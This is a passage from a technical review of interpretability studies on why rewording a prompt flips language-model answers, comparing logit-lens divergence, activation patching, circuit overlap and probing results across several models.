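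| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs | First divergence, flipped pairs | First divergence, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 17.2 | 19.5 |

The flip rates are surprisingly high, given that they are shares of all pairs, including problems the model got wrong to begin with. Mistral's rate of 63.1% in the number group means it solved at least that share of the originals. Han and colleagues don't give the models' accuracy on the originals in their main results, but mention that recent open models routinely exceed 75% on GSM8K. If Mistral solved 75%, then 84% of its correct answers in that group became wrong after a change like "$5" to "5 dollars".

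By comparison, Faghih and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B's result on the original wording differed from its majority result over several rewordings on only about 13% of school maths problems, although using a majority makes the test milder. Scoring might explain part of the gap, though this is only a guess. A model that reads "5 dollars" may be more likely to write "18 dollars", which a strict scorer expecting "18" would mark wrong. The flip counts for Llama also differ slightly, since 33.5% of 677 pairs is 227, but a later experiment on all of Llama's flips lists 222.

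In all three models, flipped pairs diverged about two layers earlier than the others. Differences in the kind of change could explain some of this gap. About 70% of Mistral's flipped pairs had a new number format, compared with 33% of its other pairs. If a new number format makes the top tokens diverge earlier whether or not the answer flips, flipped pairs will diverge earlier on average even if divergence is unrelated to flipping. Han and colleagues pooled the two kinds of change, so their averages can't rule this out.

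The first divergence layer is also a poor predictor of which answers flip. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair diverged earlier than a randomly chosen pair that didn't flip, was 0.579 for Mistral, 0.540 for Llama and 0.605 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's effect sizes for Llama and Qwen (0.451 and 0.395) suggest a stronger relationship, but they don't fit these AUCs, which imply about 0.08 and 0.21.

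A second measure, the cascading amplification index, is the share of layers, after the first divergence, where the two readouts moved further apart. It predicted flips somewhat better for Mistral (an AUC of 0.679) and Llama (0.593) but worse for Qwen (0.560). For Mistral, the readouts moved apart at 62% of these layers in pairs that flipped and 55% in pairs that didn't, so the two groups must overlap a great deal.

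Even a strong result would provide little evidence about late answers, because two prompts can diverge at a different layer from the one where the answer emerges. For example, at layer 9, the logit lens might rank " a" first for "The capital of France is" and " the" first for "France has as its capital the city of". The first divergence layer is then 9, although " Paris" may not emerge until layer 26 under either wording. Two prompts could also have the same top token at every layer up to 31 and then end on " Paris" and " Lyon".

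The models in this experiment also had to write out a solution before giving the answer after a marker. Han and colleagues analysed the position of the answer token, and they acknowledge that a rewording may have its effects at earlier steps of the reasoning. If a model made a mistake in its written solution, the text just before the answer would differ between the two versions. That text could then make the readouts diverge at a low layer, and the rewording would be only an indirect cause.

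### Trying to undo the flips

To find the layers responsible, Han and colleagues took the first 60 pairs for each model in which rewording flipped the answer, and ran the reworded problem again. They patched in the states from the original wording, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two versions differed. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a bottleneck, while those of the other two models are spread across many layers.

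The near-zero results are odd because patching the lowest layers should almost undo the rewording, so even a widely spread failure should be recoverable. One possible explanation is that "5 dollars" and "$5" can take different numbers of tokens, so the positions no longer line up. If so, the zero for Qwen may reflect the patching method more than the model.

Llama's 43 successes are ambiguous for a related reason. Han and colleagues used their diagnostics to choose layers 3 to 5 for retraining in Llama. If patching worked mainly around those layers, it may have done little more than restore the original wording.

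They also zeroed one attention or MLP sublayer at a time. For Qwen, removing an attention sublayer somewhere in the network restored the right answer in 24 of 60 cases, and removing an MLP did so in 29, although patching had restored none. In Mistral, an average of only about one attention sublayer per problem had this effect. This could easily happen if the model was nearly tied between two answers, because with about 30 layers to try, removing one of them may well be enough to switch the answer back. To distinguish this from a real repair, we would also need to know how often the same removals make right answers wrong.

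More general repairs had modest success. Adding the average difference between the original and reworded states to a layer corrected 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Retraining layers 3 to 5 corrected 11.3% of Llama's. Llama's flips were the easiest to correct, as Han and colleagues had predicted from the patching results.

### When the right and wrong answers part

Yu and colleagues measured something closer to the answer itself. For a few questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in the original wording and incorrectly in a paraphrase, they used the logit lens to compare two tokens at every layer: *y*, the first token of the correct answer, and *r*, the first token of the wrong answer given to the paraphrase. They calculated

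$$\Delta^{l} = \ln p^{\,l}(y) - \ln p^{\,l}(r) = z^{\,l}_{y} - z^{\,l}_{r}$$

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator. The result is a margin against one competing answer, calculated at every layer instead of only the last.

In one case, the correct answer was "Greek", but two paraphrases of the question produced "film" and "English". In another, a paraphrase changed the answer from "spanish" to "unknown". The original wording and the paraphrase produced little difference in the model's early and middle layers. In the later layers, the model's preference for the correct token grew under the original wording but shifted towards the wrong token under the paraphrase. Yu and colleagues conclude that these failures coincide with a late shift in preference rather than an early breakdown in how the model represents the question.

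The heat maps are presented as diagnostic evidence, not as proof of a cause. They cover only four paraphrases, each chosen because the answer had flipped, so the preferences had to differ by the last layer. The small differences in the early layers are also hard to interpret, because the logit lens may be unable to decode either answer there.

A further test used more examples but has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues took the last token's vector at layer 18 of 36, first for each question alone and then for the question followed by the model's answer. When a paraphrase caused an error, adding the answers usually moved the vectors for the original and the paraphrase further apart. When the paraphrase caused no error, the distance tended to shrink or stay about the same. But a wrong answer is different text from a right one, so the vectors would probably move apart even if the model had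 processed the question normally.

Simple features of the wording didn't explain the failures either. The paraphrases that caused errors were only slightly longer and more complex on average than those that didn't, and the two groups overlapped heavily in length and grammatical depth.

Early divergence and a late shift in preference can both occur in the same pair of prompts. Here is an invented example from a 32-layer model:

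| Layer | Top token, original | Top token, reworded | Lead of " Paris" over " Lyon", original | Lead of " Paris" over " Lyon", reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | " a" | " the" | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 16 | " city" | " city" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 24 | " the" | " the" | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 32 | " Paris" | " Lyon" | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The top tokens first diverge at layer 8, but they are common words unrelated to the answer. The preference between the two cities stays similar until layer 24, then reverses. Han and colleagues would record the divergence at layer 8, while Yu and colleagues would record the later reversal.

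A difference between two prompts can also start small and grow. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave three language models and three vision-language models the same content with different instructions. The instructions changed the internal states by 0.0001 to 0.01 on their scale in the early layers, and the change grew almost steadily to between 0.1 and 1 in the top layers. Their example instructions ask for different things, such as a story's topic and its emotion, so the growth may look different for two wordings of one question.

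The layer where the preferences diverge therefore isn't necessarily the layer that causes the error. The two wordings already differ at the embeddings. A small difference in what the model encodes at " France" may have no visible effect on " Paris" and " Lyon" until a late layer uses it. The heat map could look much the same whether the early layers encoded the question badly and the late layers processed the result normally, or the late layers processed a good encoding incorrectly. Distinguishing these two cases requires changing something inside the model.

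### A late layer in a counting task

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) intervened in a late layer in a much simpler task. The prompt contains the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and the model has to give the count. Three of five small models got this wrong, including Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers and answered 14.

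Venkatesh used the logit lens to track which number had the highest logit. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 14 after layer 22, then the correct answer, 10, after layers 24 and 25. A single late sublayer, the MLP of layer 26, then put 14 ahead again.

Five wordings of the instruction gave three different answers:

| Wording, by its label in the study | Top number entering layer 26 | Top number leaving layer 26 | Model's answer |
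|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| How many | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The wording affects which number leads when the computation reaches layer 26, but that number doesn't determine the model's answer. The leading number was 10 for both "original" and "how many", but only "how many" led to the right answer. With "tally", the leading number was 8, but the model answered 10.

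The MLP at layer 26 pushed towards the wrong answer with both wordings, by 1.75 logits for "original" and 1.06 for "how many". The final answers may have differed because 10 had a large enough lead to stay ahead in one case but not in the other, though Venkatesh doesn't report the leads. Venkatesh concludes that the cause of the layer's wrong number must lie earlier in the model.

The right answer to the "tally" wording became the top-ranked answer only in the last two layers, later than the right answer to "how many" and any of the wrong answers. One prompt isn't enough to tell whether late answers are generally reliable.

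Removing the MLP at layer 26 didn't correct the model's answer. When Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero, the logit for 10 rose by 2.25 relative to the logit for 14, but the model still answered 14. When the output was replaced with its average from prompts that listed different words, the model answered 11. So the MLP contributes to the error, but other parts of the network must too.

Changing the list had a clearer effect than changing the instruction. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples, Llama-3.2-3B counted correctly, and the same MLP pushed towards the right answer by 2.1 to 4.1 logits. The MLP's effect depended on how the list was separated, so a researcher who looked only at the original prompt might have called it the source of a wrong answer.

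Linear probes recovered the count almost perfectly from the layers where the wrong answer took over, and Venkatesh argues from this that the model represents the count throughout and fails only to output it. But every extra apple also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probes, trained on just 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples, could have picked up the prompt's length instead of a count the model had computed. Darade and Thorat found with number bases that a probe can recover a quantity the model doesn't use.

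These internal measurements come from one prompt per condition, and the task was counting, not factual recall. The study is most useful as a demonstration that a small change in wording can alter both the state entering a late layer and that layer's effect, and that neither alone predicts the answer.

### Do two wordings use the same components?

Researchers can also check whether the model uses the same parts for both wordings. A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLPs that account for a behaviour, together with the connections between them. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in models that rate text, for example by scoring its grammar from 1 to 5.

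They used pairs of prompts, one with a high correct rating and one with a low correct rating. For each connection, they multiplied the difference in the sender's activation between the two prompts by the rating's sensitivity to the receiver's input. This estimates how patching that connection would change the rating, without patching each one separately. They ranked the connections by this estimate and kept the top 200.

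For two circuits *A* and *B*, they measured

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each circuit has 200 connections, an overlap of 75% means they share 171, and an overlap of 42% means they share 119.

One rewording changed "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." A second version also renamed labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The ranges cover three rating tasks.

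| Model | Change | Overlap of connections | Overlap of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction reworded | 66.5–74.9% | 79.7–86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Labels renamed too | 42.4–55.7% | 55.0–63.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction reworded | 53.5–55.0% | 61.9–74.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Labels renamed too | 42.4–49.7% | 57.5–58.5% |

These overlaps need a baseline, because a circuit also changes somewhat when researchers trace it on different examples. Feldhus and colleagues report 65% to 80% overlap between circuits traced on two random halves of the same data. Rewording the instruction therefore changed Qwen's circuits about as much as a new sample of examples would. Feldhus and colleagues say the same of rewording in general, but Gemma's overlaps were below 65%.

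Renaming the labels changed the circuits more. Circuits for two different rating tasks shared 24% to 49% of their connections, and in Gemma, the circuits before and after renaming overlapped hardly more than some of those pairs did. Random sets of connections overlapped by 5% at most, so a good part of each circuit remained.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar degree of overlap for another task. It traced the components that affect the confidence ratings Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gives its answers to factual questions. Across three rewordings of the request for a rating, six to eight of the ten most important components stayed in the top ten.

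None of these overlaps measures how often the output changed. Two circuits that share few connections can still produce the same answer, and identical circuits can produce different answers if the wording changes the values that pass through them. Each circuit is also an average over many prompts, so it can't explain why one answer changed and another didn't.

Asking for a different kind of answer may matter more than rewording the instruction. In one example from Feldhus and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. They propose that the model makes the same judgment for both formats in a shared group of middle and late components, and that separate components near the end turn that judgment into a number or a word.

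To test this, the researchers recorded the shared components' activations on a prompt that deserved the top rating, then inserted those activations while the model processed a yes-or-no prompt that it normally answered "no." In Qwen2.5-7B, this switched the answer in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks. But across all the models, it switched more than half of the answers in only 7 of 24 combinations of model and task, five of them with Qwen2.5-7B.

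Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the late components, which they think don't always use a judgment made in another format. They acknowledge that in those models the shared components' activations may themselves depend on the format. The experiment gives much stronger evidence of a late formatting problem in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other models. If the explanation is right, changing the format could change a model's answer without changing the judgment it formed in earlier layers.

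### How long the wording stays visible

If later layers represented only a question's meaning, two wordings of the same question would become indistinguishable before a late answer appeared. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but has a different meaning. A made-up example is "The capital of France is", "France has as its capital the city of" and "The capital of Italy is". At each layer, they checked whether the original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

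Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often picked the distractor. They did better in the later layers, but shared words continued to cause errors through the final layer. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens generally worked better than using only the last one, though performance with averaged vectors dipped around the middle of the network before recovering.

Probes that identified each input token from its vector showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered before declining again near the end, so information about the exact words isn't lost steadily from layer to layer.

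This is some evidence against the idea that late layers are especially sensitive to wording, since the models separated true paraphrases from lookalikes best in those layers. But Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between vectors, not changes in answers. Two vectors can be far apart and still give " Paris" the same logit, or close together and still produce different answers when the top two logits are nearly tied.

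The form of a prompt can affect a model's late layers even for facts the model has learned well. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) tested Llama models on chemical elements, using eleven templates to complete, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", and eleven questions, such as "What is the atomic number of Mg?"

For the completion prompts, they plotted the last token's vectors from Llama-3.1-70B. At the first layer, prompts with similar vocabulary clustered together, whatever the element. By layer 50 of 80, the eleven wordings for each element formed their own small cluster, which persisted through to the last layer. This looks more favourable than the results from Rizwan and colleagues, but the prompts were short and had no distractors. A two-dimensional plot can also hide differences that affect the output.

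Lei and Cooper then trained probes to predict an element's group, its column in the periodic table. In the later layers, the probes did much worse on questions than on completion prompts. This gap widened with depth and was larger in smaller models. They explain that the reply to a question often begins with a word like "The", so the last layers prepare that word and temporarily discard the fact, whereas the model must output the fact immediately after a completion prompt.

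A similar loss occurred when the prompt asked about a different property of the element. Through the early and middle layers, a probe could predict an element's group about as well from prompts about its atomic number as from prompts about the group itself. In the later layers, its predictions from the atomic number prompts became much less accurate. The last layers seem to keep mainly the information needed to predict the next token.

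Rewording "The atomic number of Mg is" as a question could make "12" appear in a later layer at the prompt's last position, or not appear there at all, even though the model's knowledge and final answer stay the same.
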